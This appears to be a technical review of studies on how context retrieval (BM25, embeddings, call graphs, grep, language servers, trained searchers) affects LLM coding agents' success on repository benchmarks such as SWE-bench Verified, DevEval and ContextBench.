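| Files chosen by BM25 | 45 (1.96%) |
| Files changed by the fix | 110 (4.80%) |
| The same files, cut to the changed lines and their surroundings | 136 (5.93%) |

Better selection of context more than doubled the number of issues that Claude 2 resolved, and removing most of the remaining text raised it further. But the model still failed on 94% of the issues when the prompt showed it almost exactly which lines needed changing. Writing the fix was the main obstacle in 2023, so even perfect search could have raised the score by only a few points. This is weak evidence about current models, which fail far less often at writing the fix.

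For one of the other models, SWE-Llama 13b, the comparison exaggerated the value of selecting the right files. The model scored 0.70% with BM25 and 3.97% with oracle files. Jimenez and colleagues had trained it on prompts that contained only oracle files, so it had learned to edit every file in its prompt. This lowered its score when BM25 supplied files that needed no change.

The oracle score isn't a strict upper limit on what a selection could score, because the files that a fix changes may not include all the code a model needs to understand the problem. In the coupon example, the oracle selection is `clock.py` alone. Given only an issue about coupons and a two-line function that returns the time, a model would have to guess how they are connected. All three files would be a better selection, even though the fix doesn't change the other two. The oracle files can also contain thousands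 of irrelevant lines, which is presumably why the shortened version did better. And a different fix that also passes the tests might change other files.

The oracle selection also tells the model which files to edit, which no search tool could do. Part of the improvement from 45 issues to 110 may come from that hint and not from the code itself. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making repositories run faster, still uses this comparison. It gives models either BM25 results or the files that the developers changed.

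### Following calls to find what a function needs

In more recent studies, the model writes a whole function, given the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a description of what it should do. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of functions that pass the tests on the first attempt.

The code that a new function needs is often not the code that looks most like it. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library that handles file paths. The new function, `iteratepath`, splits a path into its parts and should first call an existing function, `normpath`, to clean the path up. The similarity between `normpath` and the description of `iteratepath` is 0.592, but the cut-off for the top five snippets is 0.792, so a search that returns only those five misses `normpath`.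 RepoScope, an earlier method based on a code graph, also misses it because it starts from the functions that the new code imports, and `normpath` is in the same file and needs no import.

Their system, DyCoder, has the model explore the calls between functions and builds only the part of the graph that it visits:

1. The model sees a tree of the repository's folders and files and names the files that look relevant. DyCoder adds the file that will contain the new function if the model left it out.
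2. The model sees the names of the functions in those files and picks some as starting points.
3. The model reads one function and lists the functions that it calls. DyCoder drops any name that doesn't exist in the repository and adds the rest to the candidates. The model then chooses the next function to read, for up to ten steps.
4. The model picks the five most useful functions that it has read. DyCoder adds the ten functions most similar to the description, and the model writes its answer.

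In the path example, a model that starts with the similar functions `parts` and `join` will soon reach `normpath`, because both call it.

The paper reports average relative improvements of 25.63% on CoderEval and 59.73% on DevEval, but these averages include some weak competitors. Compared with RepoScope, the strongest competitor, DyCoder raised Pass@1 from 40.72% to 46.96% on CoderEval and from 38.00% to 40.84% on DevEval, averaged over Qwen3-Coder-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini. DyCoder used two and a half times as many tokens as RepoScope but was 7.4 times as fast, taking 148 seconds against 1,096. RepoScope spent 875 seconds of that time preparing its index and graph, so the difference would be smaller for a team that could reuse the graph for many functions.

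Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each one contributed. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pass@1 was as follows:

| Code in the prompt | CoderEval (230 functions) | DevEval (1,825 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the signature and description | 24.35% | 12.90% |
| Similar functions | 41.57% | 22.94% |
| Similar functions, and functions the model picked from the file lists | 46.52% | 42.40% |
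| Full DyCoder, which also follows calls | 49.48% | 46.88% |

In DyCoder, following function calls added three points on CoderEval, or about seven functions, and four and a half points on DevEval. The step before it added more on both benchmarks, and far more on DevEval. In that step, the model looks through the names of files and functions and picks the promising ones. Any coding agent that can list a folder and open a file does much the same, so agents already have most of what DyCoder adds to similarity search.

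### Context that looks relevant but lacks what the task needs

Selecting the wrong code does more harm when the prompt's length is tightly limited, because each irrelevant snippet takes space from a useful one. *Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "context utility dilution", where the prompt is full of code that resembles the task but lacks the code that determines how to do it.

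One example is `get_user_config`, a function that decides which of several settings files a program should use. The project already has a helper function, `get_config`, that reads and merges settings, but the task description doesn't mention it. A similarity search limited to 4,000 tokens filled the prompt with documentation that used the same words as the description, and it left out the helper. Without the helper and the other code it needed, the model made mistakes such as parsing the settings file itself or returning the project's shared default settings instead of a copy.

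Rivet assembles its prompt in three stages. It first ranks files by shared words, by similarity of meaning and by their import links to other high-ranking files, then merges the rankings and keeps the top six. Next it follows links from those files to the functions they use, the places that call them, and the project's configuration. Finally it fits the results into the limit. If a function is too long, Rivet tries keeping only its signature or a short summary before dropping it. For the coupon issue, the first stage would probably find `coupons.py`, and the second would follow the call from `is_active` to `now` and add `clock.py`.

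Pan and colleagues compared Rivet with eight other methods on DevEval and on RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 functions. They used four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Rivet had the highest Pass@1 in all 16 combinations. Its lead over the best competitor averaged between 3.73 and 5.15 points, depending on the benchmark and the limit, but individual leads ranged from 0.29 points, which is a single function, to 10.14 points. With 4,000 tokens, Rivet averaged 54.51%, while the best competing methods averaged 52.47% with 8,000.

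One of the eight methods received the true location of the new function and the code around it. It still scored at least 9 points below Rivet in every combination, so knowing where to write wasn't enough. Rivet also needed to start from the right files. Replacing its first stage with a plain similarity search lowered Pass@1 by an average of 21.72 points, because the second stage then followed links from the wrong files. Removing the second stage lowered it by 16.84 points, and removing the third lowered it by 2.88.

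The evidence for particular kinds of link is weaker. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on DevEval, removing any one kind changed the score by less than half a point, because the remaining links mostly led to the same code. On RepoExec, removing the links to callers lowered the score by 10.14 points, but removing the links to configuration as well lowered it by only 8.73, so these figures don't precisely measure how much each kind contributes.

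With DeepSeek-V3.2, DyCoder scored about 47% on DevEval and Rivet about 60%, but these scores aren't comparable. Basic similarity retrieval scored 31.87% in the DyCoder study and 49.64% in the Rivet study, so most of the gap between the two systems may come from differences in setup. One known difference is that the DyCoder study counted 209 functions as failures even though their tests failed with the correct solution too.

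### Giving the model all the relevant code

If a model fails because its prompt lacks something, it should succeed when nothing is missing. Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) tested this in *RECUBE* by putting all the relevant code into the prompt. They hand-picked 40 groups of files from 20 popular Python repositories, each group with a distinct job. They then chose important files from each group, 366 in all, and emptied them one at a time, leaving only the function signatures and any descriptions. The model had to rebuild each file from the rest of its group, the project's documentation and a list of the project's software dependencies. This "full context" averaged 71,000 tokens and was usually only part of the repository.

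Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about 29 tests per file, based on how the rest of the code uses the file. GPT-5 passed every test for 37.57% of the files, the highest score of the eight models in this condition. On average, it passed 60.43% of a file's tests. The failures can't be due to retrieval, because the model was given the whole group. But some of the missing behaviour may have been impossible to work out. More than half of the emptied files had no written descriptions of their functions, and the code that uses a function doesn't always show every detail of what it should do.

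Hong and colleagues also ran three of the models as agents that explored the same files with ordinary shell commands, then gave the agents tools based on a code graph. The main tool lists the places that call or import the missing code, along with related classes and similar files. If `coupons.py` were empty, for example, the tool would list `checkout.py`, which uses `is_active(coupon)` as an `if` condition, so the function has to return something true or false. The table gives the share of files for which each model passed every test.

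| Model | Full context in one prompt | Agent with shell commands | Agent with graph tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33.43% | 31.22% | 38.78% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25.34% | 25.76% | 28.45% |
| Devstral Small | 21.76% | 23.82% | 25.76% |

GPT-5 Mini gained the most from the tools, scoring 7.56 points higher than the same agent without them. That put it slightly ahead of GPT-5 with full context, although the researchers didn't run GPT-5 as an agent. The cost hardly changed, at about 12 cents per file.

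An agent with grep could have found the same callers by searching for the function's name. The tools seem to have helped because they led agents to open more of the calling files: both of the agents that the researchers analysed opened a larger share of them when they had the tools. Callers are also unusually valuable in this task, because when a file is empty, the code that uses it is the best evidence of what it should contain. An agent fixing a bug can usually read the faulty function itself. The toolkit also included a syntax checker, which may account for part of the gain.

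### When the agent can search for itself

In a single-prompt experiment, a model that doesn't receive a function it needs has to guess. Suppose the prompt for the coupon issue contains `coupons.py` but not `clock.py`. The model sees the call to `now` but can't look it up, so a method that adds `clock.py` might turn a failure into a success. An agent could find and open the file with one or two commands, so the same method would save it only a little searching. The gain in the experiment therefore includes the benefit of any code that an agent could easily have found on its own.

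The results in *RECUBE* suggest that this is a large part of the explanation. With only shell commands, all three agents scored within about two points of what they had scored when given a hand-picked selection of all the relevant code, and two scored slightly higher. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, agents that could search were also given retrieved code at the start, and their resolution rate didn't change.

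Rivet's results are not clearly an exception, even though its tests used an agent harness. GPT-5 mini with Rivet beat the larger GPT-5 without it on DevEval, by 64.93% to 58.90%, but GPT-5 can hardly have explored the repositories much, because it cost only $7.79 for all 1,825 functions, or less than half a cent each. The shell-command agent in *RECUBE* ran on the cheaper GPT-5 Mini and cost 12 cents per file over about 21 turns, though its tasks were different. Pan and colleagues also don't report how GPT-5 mini did in the same harness without Rivet, which would be the fairer comparison.

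The correct file is also easier to find in these tasks than in most real ones. Rivet ranked it first for 90% of the DevEval functions, and the researchers note that the descriptions often name the function to write. The coupon issue, by contrast, doesn't name `clock.py` or `now`. Neither DevEval nor RepoExec includes changes that span several files. The limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens are also very tight for models that can now accept about a million.

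Such limits still exist inside some agents. A search sub-agent that has to fit its findings into a short report could do what Rivet does and keep only a signature or a one-line summary of `now` when there is no room for the whole function.

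## Studies that score retrieval against known relevant code

When a coding agent searches a repository for itself and then fails the hidden tests, the result doesn't show why. The agent may never have opened the right file, or it may have read all the right code and written a bad fix. Comparing the code the agent looked at with the gold context separates these cases. Researchers can score a plain search tool the same way, without running an agent or testing a patch.

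### How researchers decide which code was needed

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had experienced developers mark the gold context by hand for *ContextBench*. They pooled 4,497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two multilingual benchmarks, then removed duplicates. They favoured tasks that few agents had solved and fixes that touched many scattered files. This left 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages.

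An annotator traces function calls, inheritance and data flow from each place that the accepted fix edits, and marks the code that a programmer would need to see. For the coupon bug, an annotator would start at `now` in `clock.py`, follow its return value into `is_active`, and probably mark all three files.

GPT-5 then attempts the fix several times, using only the marked code from the repository. If any attempt passes the tests, the marked code was evidently enough, and a second annotator removes whatever looks redundant. If every attempt fails, another annotator marks the code independently and GPT-5 tries again, for up to two more rounds. If those rounds also fail, the three annotators compare their versions and agree on a final one. For the hardest tasks, agreement between annotators is therefore the only check on the gold context. The gold context averages four files and about 460 lines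 per task.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a different fix would need different code, using 82 tasks that each had two working patches. The gold contexts for the two patches had 95% of their code in common, but the patches in each pair did the same thing and were only written differently. The two possible fixes for the coupon bug differ more than these patches do.

The annotation took four months. For *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that work by using the records of successful agents. They took 848 issues that strong models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had solved at least twice, and started with the lines that every successful run had read. A language model then proposed additions from lines that only some runs had read, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The average gold context has 4.3 files, about as many as in *ContextBench*,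 but 1,578 lines, more than three times as many. One likely reason is that agents often open far more of a file than they need, and any unneeded lines that every successful run read count as gold.

*CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two standards of relevance. The strict one counts only the chunks of code that the accepted fix edited. The broad one covers supporting code, which the researchers found by running an agent on each task and having language models vote on whether each chunk it opened was relevant. One issue in the Go version of gRPC, a networking library, has 2 relevant chunks by the strict standard and 121 by the broad one. A search that returned only the two edited chunks would have 100% recall by the strict standard and less than 2% by the broad one.

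All three benchmarks start from issues or pull requests, but agents also need to search at other points in their work. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, collected 427 samples from the development records of 25 repositories. In 345 of them, there is something to find:

| What the agent or search tool receives | What it has to find | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of a code change | The related tests | 106 |
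| A reviewer's comment and the file it refers to | Other files needed to act on the comment | 80 |
| The output of a failing test | The source files that cause the failure | 101 |
| One edit and its purpose | Other files that the edit affects | 58 |

If the shop had a coupon test, its failure message would probably mention coupons and `is_active`, and the file to find would be `clock.py`. The remaining 82 samples have no right answer in the repository, so the best response is to return nothing.

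### Simple and elaborate harnesses

Li and colleagues ran five agents, all using GPT-5, on 500 of their tasks. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, explores the repository with ordinary shell commands. SWE-agent and OpenHands add commands for viewing and navigating files. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps that includes an embedding-based search, and Prometheus searches a code graph.

| Agent | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Tasks resolved |
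|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 45.2% |

The researchers conclude that elaborate harnesses add little to retrieval and may be over-engineered. That conclusion holds if F1 is the right measure, because the simplest agent, mini-SWE-agent, has the highest F1 by a wide margin. But its lead comes entirely from precision. Three of the four more elaborate agents found a larger share of the needed files and resolved more tasks. Prometheus resolved the most, even though two thirds of the files it retrieved were not in the gold context.

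The differences in resolution rate are small. Prometheus resolved 256 tasks and mini-SWE-agent 236. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 percentage points, so a four-point lead could easily be chance. The agents also write and test patches differently, so the lead could come from something other than searching. The table doesn't establish that a code graph helps, but it also shows no sign that retrieving many unneeded files did harm.

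Across the five agents, file recall correlates with the resolution rate at 0.86, and F1 at −0.09. This suggests that recall is the better predictor of the resolution rate, but five agents is a very small sample. Without Agentless, the correlation for recall falls to 0.58.

Li and colleagues also compared four models from 2025 in an adapted version of mini-SWE-agent, according to ContextBench's leaderboard. The second-to-last column gives what they call the usage drop, which measures how much of the retrieved code the agent did not end up using.

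| Model | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Usage drop | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.196 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.179 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.435 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.431 | 36.4% |

The models rank in the same order by file recall and by tasks resolved. This is weaker evidence that recall helps than it seems, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both searching and writing patches. At the level of lines, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had higher recall than precision, but Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision than recall. This contradicts the paper's claim that all the models favour recall.

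The usage drop ranges from 0.18 to 0.44, so agents regularly found relevant code and then didn't use it. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to declare which code it considered essential. In the coupon example, an agent might open `clock.py`, leave it off this list, and convert the expiry date in `coupons.py` instead. Better search wouldn't help that agent, because it had already found the file. But the list is an imperfect record of what a model used, because a file missing from it may still be in the context and may have influenced the patch.

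The models also differed in how much code they read at a time. GPT-5 retrieved about 119 lines per step over six steps, while Devstral 2 retrieved about 12 lines per step over 22 steps. Devstral 2 cost twice as much per task, 91 cents compared with 45 cents for GPT-5.

### Search tools that return a single list

Embedding models do well on traditional code-search tests, where a typical query describes a function the model has to find. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of this ability carries over to issues. They used NDCG@10, a score out of 100 for the first ten results that gives more credit for relevant chunks near the top. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models they tested, scored 71.7 on traditional code search. It scored 20.3 for finding the chunks to edit on 5,061 issues and change requests from 632 repositories, and 34.4 on the smaller set with broad gold contexts.

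Part of the problem is training. After further training on pull requests from other projects, the same model's score for finding the chunks to edit rose to 32.8. A version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 26.5 after the same training, higher than the 8-billion-parameter model without it. The wording of the request also matters. When a language model rewrote the issues as short requests that a programmer might type to an assistant, the original 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.3 to 17.2. The rewriting removed clutter but could also remove names and phrases that pointed to the code.

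In *SWE-Explore*, every method had to return five regions of code. Five general-purpose agents using GPT-5.4, including Codex and Claude Code, found between 64% and 68% of the needed files. BM25 found 8%, a small embedding model 9%, and TF-IDF, another keyword-ranking method, 14%.

One of the issues was that `fowlkes_mallows_score`, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gave wrong results for large numbers. All five general-purpose agents found both the function and its tests. BM25 ranked the project's issue template, pull request template and contribution guide above the function, and TF-IDF returned only templates and documentation. A search tool for agents could skip such files, so BM25 would probably do better in practice. The limit of five regions also makes BM25 look worse than it would with a longer list.

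Qin and Xie let each search tool return 20 files, and the gap between methods was smaller. They also found that the best method depends on the task. RepoMap, in the table below, ranks files by their paths, the names they define and the references between them.

| Search tool | Recall on all 345 samples | Recall on the 101 test failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.703 | 0.797 |
| RepoMap | 0.633 | 0.837 |
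| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.631 | 0.505 |
| BM25 | 0.445 | 0.493 |

The output of a failing test often names the test but not the code that caused the failure. Embedding models therefore tended to return test files, while RepoMap could follow the connection from a test to the source file. Merging the rankings of RepoMap and the larger embedding model raised recall on test failures to 0.880. These averages depend heavily on a few projects, and a quarter of the samples come from Gin, a web framework. When each repository counts equally, RepoMap's overall recall drops from 0.633 to 0.462, close to BM25's 0.432.

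After finding the right file, an agent still has to find the relevant lines in it. The median gold file in this benchmark has 515 lines, and the relevant part is typically about 27 lines long.

### Agents that never open the right file

Qin and Xie also recorded which files agents opened on 287 of the samples. GPT-5.4 mini opened no gold files on 35% of them, and Codex opened none on 27% with GPT-5.4 and 29% with GPT-5.5. Some of these misses may not matter, because Qin and Xie don't claim to have labelled every useful file. Still, the misses are frequent enough to suggest that a search tool could sometimes help.

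The larger embedding model listed a gold file among its top 20 on 79% of the samples, slightly more often than Codex with GPT-5.4 opened one. On 17% of the samples only the embedding model found a gold file, and on 10% only the agent did. But most files in a list of 20 are wrong, and agents are much better at choosing a few. The agents' final selections had a file F1 of 0.31 to 0.33, while the top three files from the smaller embedding model scored 0.12.

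The researchers then tested, on 45 samples, whether giving Codex with GPT-5.5 some files at the start would help. It could then list folders, run grep and read files before submitting a final set of three files.

| Files provided at the start | Runs that reached a gold file | F1 of the final files | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| Random files, none of them gold | 33 | 0.34 | 8.5 |
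| Results of a keyword search | 36 | 0.40 | 6.2 |
| Merged results of embeddings and RepoMap | 36 | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| Gold files | 45 | 0.63 | 4.2 |

Giving Codex random wrong files produced most of the gain in reaching a gold file. With no files to start from, Codex stopped after fewer than four tool calls on average. The irrelevant files seem to have made it search longer and so find more. In a study that compared retrieved files only with no files, all of this improvement would have appeared to come from the search tool. The merged results led to only three more successes than random files did, although Codex also used about three fewer tool calls per run and made a somewhat better final selection. Each condition had one run per sample, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

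### When there is nothing to find

Sometimes an issue can't be fixed by changing code in the repository. Suppose a customer of the online shop complains that discount emails arrive hours late, and the cause is a slow email provider. The agent will still get plausible-looking files, as with the search for gift cards, and it may start changing code that works.

Qin and Xie included 50 real issues of this kind, where the maintainers had traced the problem to another project, an outside service or a user's mistake. They added 32 artificial cases by pairing an issue with the wrong repository. They then tried a rule that makes the search tool return nothing if its best score is below a threshold. With this rule, a keyword-ranking tool correctly returned nothing in all 32 artificial cases, but in only 17 of the 50 real ones. An issue about an outside service can share many words with the code, unlike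 an issue about the wrong project.

When the researchers set the threshold using only real cases, all three search tools did worse with the rule than when they always returned results. The keyword tool's overall success rate fell from 49.9% to 29.4%, because the threshold also blocked many searches that would have found the right file. The experiment didn't test more complex rules, such as GitLab's confidence level.

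### Repositories that the model remembers

A model may be able to locate code in a project without searching if the project appeared many times in its training data. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the text of issues from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to name the file with the bug. The models were right up to 76% of the time.

The models could have got this result without memorising three quarters of the fixes. An issue may quote an error message containing the file's path, and a model that knows how a popular project is organised can often work out where a feature is. But remembering a fix and knowing a project's layout are both problems for a study of retrieval, because either can let an agent go straight to the right file whatever search tool it has. Such knowledge would be little use in a private repository like the shop's.

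*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program makes familiar repositories less familiar by changing how they are presented, but not what the code does. Renaming `clock.py` and updating every import would be one such change. On SWE-bench Verified, these changes lowered the resolution rate by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. The agents also took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository and locating the code to change. The extra searching is what one would expect if the agents had been relying on memory, though some of the drop in resolution rate could be because the altered code is harder to read.

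SWE-bench Verified may be an extreme case, because it consists of fairly simple bug fixes in well-known open-source projects, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* It is one of the sources for *ContextBench*, *SWE-Explore* and *CORE-Bench*. Qin and Xie collected their own samples, but these also come from public projects.

Memory makes comparisons between agents and simpler search tools less fair. GPT-5.4 probably has some memory of scikit-learn from training, which BM25 lacks, so some of the agents' large lead in *SWE-Explore* may not come from searching. Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed a possible sign of this in their own data, where models fixed more bugs on the easier tasks when they saw no code than when they saw a quarter of the gold context.

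### From retrieval scores to solved tasks

*SWE-Explore* has the most direct test of whether a better retrieval score leads to more solved tasks. On 150 issues, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro write patches while seeing only the five regions of the repository that each method had returned. They used the same simple harness each time and averaged the two models' results. The table shows some of the methods, with retrieval scores averaged over the main benchmark rather than just these 150 issues.

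| Source of the visible code | Needed files found | Needed lines found | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold context | 92% | 95% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 50.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64% | 15% | 50.0% |
| OrcaLoca | 13% | 3% | 45.3% |
| AweAgent | 68% | 14% | 41.3% |
| TF-IDF | 14% | 5% | 26.0% |
| BM25 | 8% | 2% | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

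The reported correlation between the share of needed files found and the resolution rate is 0.925. Most of it comes from the gap between the agents and the other methods. When recalculated from the published averages, the correlation is 0.82 across all 14 methods but only 0.18 among the nine agents. Among the agents, AweAgent found the largest share of needed files but had the lowest resolution rate. OrcaLoca, an agent built for localization, found about as few files as TF-IDF but led to far more solved tasks. A file-level score can therefore identify a very poor search tool, but it is little help in choosing between two good ones.

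Scores for lines should be read with similar caution. CoSIL did almost as well as the gold context and found by far the most gold lines, largely because it returns whole files, which fits the idea that recall matters most. But the regions from mini-SWE-agent contained only 15% of the gold lines, and the resolution rate with them was still 50%, less than ten points below the gold context, so many of the gold lines can't have been essential. Low line recall in this benchmark is also partly a result of its rules, since an agent that names five short regions can't cover 1,578 lines.

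The researchers also removed parts of the gold context at random. On easier tasks, the resolution rate was low when half or fewer of the regions remained, but much higher when three quarters remained. Filling the gaps with unrelated code made little difference once most of the gold context was there. On harder tasks, the amount of gold context mattered much less. So for a model that can't search further, leaving out relevant code usually does more damage than including irrelevant code. For the coupon bug, leaving `clock.py` out of the prompt would do more harm than including three newsletter templates.

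These experiments, like others that choose the context in advance, probably overstate how much a normal agent depends on the first set of files. Qin and Xie make no claim about solved tasks, because the agents in their experiment could not edit code or run tests.

Finding the right code also doesn't guarantee a correct fix. At least two agent runs had solved each issue in *SWE-Explore* with the whole repository available, but models given only the gold context produced a correct patch just 59.7% of the time. Some of those failures may have occurred because the models needed code that was hidden from them, and others because they made mistakes in writing the fix. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) found the second problem in a larger project, Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Agents often found the right files but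 missed how changes in one affected another.

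## Experiments that change only the search tool

Researchers can test whether better search leads to more solved tasks by keeping the agent and its model the same and changing only how the agent looks for code. Few experiments do exactly this, because a new search tool often comes with an extra agent, a different prompt or a new limit on how much the model may read. In the experiments where the agent went on to produce a finished patch, better search mostly made the work faster or cheaper. In a few small ones, the agent also solved more tasks.

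### A trained searcher for an unchanged agent

*CodeGrep* is the most complete of these experiments. Its searcher is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue and explores the repository with grep, glob (which finds files by patterns in their paths) and a command for reading files. It can run eight commands at once and has at most four turns, including its answer. It returns a list of files, 1.3 on average. The harness adds this list to the prompt of an OpenHands agent running Qwen3-30B-A3B, which then works on the issue as usual.

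The researchers trained the searcher by reinforcement learning. It tried each issue eight times, and training made the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. They scored the attempts using relevant files identified from 67,074 recorded OpenHands runs. A file counted as relevant if the accepted fix changed it, or if an earlier agent had opened it and then written enough about it, unless a language model judged it irrelevant. This produced 31,977 training examples.

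The score is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose `coupons.py` and `clock.py` are the relevant files for the coupon issue. A searcher that returns only `clock.py` has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and scores 0.83. One that returns both files and two newsletter templates has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.56. Ordinary F1 would give both answers 0.67. The score favors precision because the main agent can search for a missing file, but an irrelevant one stays in its context. Training also gave less weight to attempts that averaged fewer than four commands per turn, so that the model would learn to search in parallel.

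The researchers measured precision and recall on a separate set of issues, then ran the agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The token counts are averages over the tasks that each version solved.

| Files added to the prompt | Precision | Recall | Tasks resolved | Tokens per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 129 (25.8%) | 631,000 |
| BM25, top two | 0.375 | 0.386 | 126 (25.2%) | 763,000 |
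| Jina embeddings, top two | 0.445 | 0.468 | 129 (25.8%) | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep, first version | 0.641 | 0.486 | 135 (27.0%) | 627,000 |
| CodeGrep, second version | 0.589 | 0.483 | 133 (26.6%) | 584,000 |
| CodeGrep, final version | 0.677 | 0.435 | 135 (27.0%) | 514,000 |

The final version of CodeGrep solved six more tasks than the agent did alone. Both runs solved 96 tasks, while 39 were solved only with CodeGrep and 33 only without it. If a coin toss had decided each of those 72 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The researchers call the gain small but reproducible. All three versions of CodeGrep did solve more tasks than the agent alone, but each comparison uses the same single run of that agent.

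The drop in token use is more convincing. Part of the 19% drop arises because the two versions solved different tasks, but on the 96 tasks that both solved, the average still fell 15%, from 525,000 tokens to 448,000. The lower figure doesn't include CodeGrep's own searching.

On one Django issue, the agent used fewer tokens with CodeGrep because it avoided a fruitless search. The issue mentioned `oauth2`, a name from someone else's code that doesn't appear in Django. Without CodeGrep, the agent searched for the name repeatedly and stopped after 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens, with no working patch. When CodeGrep's list included `related.py`, the file with the bug, the same agent produced a fix in 15 actions and 307,000 tokens.

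The researchers conclude that search helps only above a certain precision, somewhere between 0.45 and 0.68. Their table doesn't fit this well, because Jina's embeddings saved 7% of tokens with a precision of 0.445, while the first version of CodeGrep saved less than 1% with a precision of 0.641. The precision scores also favour CodeGrep, because it was trained on the same kind of labels as those in the test set.

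Cognition reports a similar pattern for SWE-grep, the parallel searcher it sells in its coding products. Pan and colleagues at the company tested it as a sub-agent on a random sample of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model. The agent solved as many tasks as it did without SWE-grep, in much less time. On the company's own search test, SWE-grep matched or beat leading models and was about ten times as fast. Some of that speed comes from hardware, because Cognition ran SWE-grep on Cerebras chips at 650 tokens per second, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at 140.

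### Replacing grep with another search tool

CodeGrep uses grep, so it doesn't test whether agents would do better with embeddings. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent four ways to search on 96 tasks: an ordinary shell with grep, a keyword index, an embedding index, and a program that chose between search methods for each query. A task counted as correct if the agent edited exactly the same files as the accepted fix. The four scores were within about 0.04 of each other, or roughly four tasks. Changing the language model mattered far more. On 30 of the tasks, scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across three models in four setups. The researchers didn't run any tests on the edited code, so the similar scores for the four search methods show only that the agent found the right files about equally often with each.

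In another experiment, they ranked files for 472 issue statements from SWE-bench Verified and scored the rankings with NDCG@10. BM25 scored 49.8 and an embedding model 53.2. They then had a language model read each issue and guess function names, file names and error terms that the code might contain. Adding these words to the query raised BM25's score to 61.3 but helped the embedding model much less. An agent with grep makes similar guesses whenever it picks a search term, which may be why it has little need for embeddings.

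Weaker models may guess less well. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compares small models trained to find code with either grep or a semantic search tool, in otherwise matching harnesses. The models with semantic search chose files more accurately at every stage of training and needed fewer searches. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with grep was better at picking the right classes and functions on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks.

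Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, also found that the effect of a search tool depended on the model. The tool was a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump to a function's definition or list every place that uses it. Unlike grep, it can distinguish the shop's `now` from `datetime.now()`. On six issues from the Python library Requests, Claude Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with the language server than with grep, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, used 26% fewer. When Opus had both tools, it never used the language server on these issues.

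Xu also had Opus list every call to a given function. Grep did badly when the function had a common name. In Hono, a web framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, switching from grep to the language server raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.70 and cut token use by 12%. In a project with distinctive names, switching made no difference.

The language server's advantage didn't carry over to editing. On six small bug fixes, Opus passed the tests in 83% of runs with grep alone and 58% when it also had the language server. When the task was to rename a function everywhere, it succeeded every time with grep and 83% of the time with a language server that returned the surrounding lines of code. The one rename it failed left the old name in a comment, because a language server doesn't count comments as uses of a function. The program would still have run, but Xu's check included a text search for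 the old name. With so few tasks, these percentages are rough.

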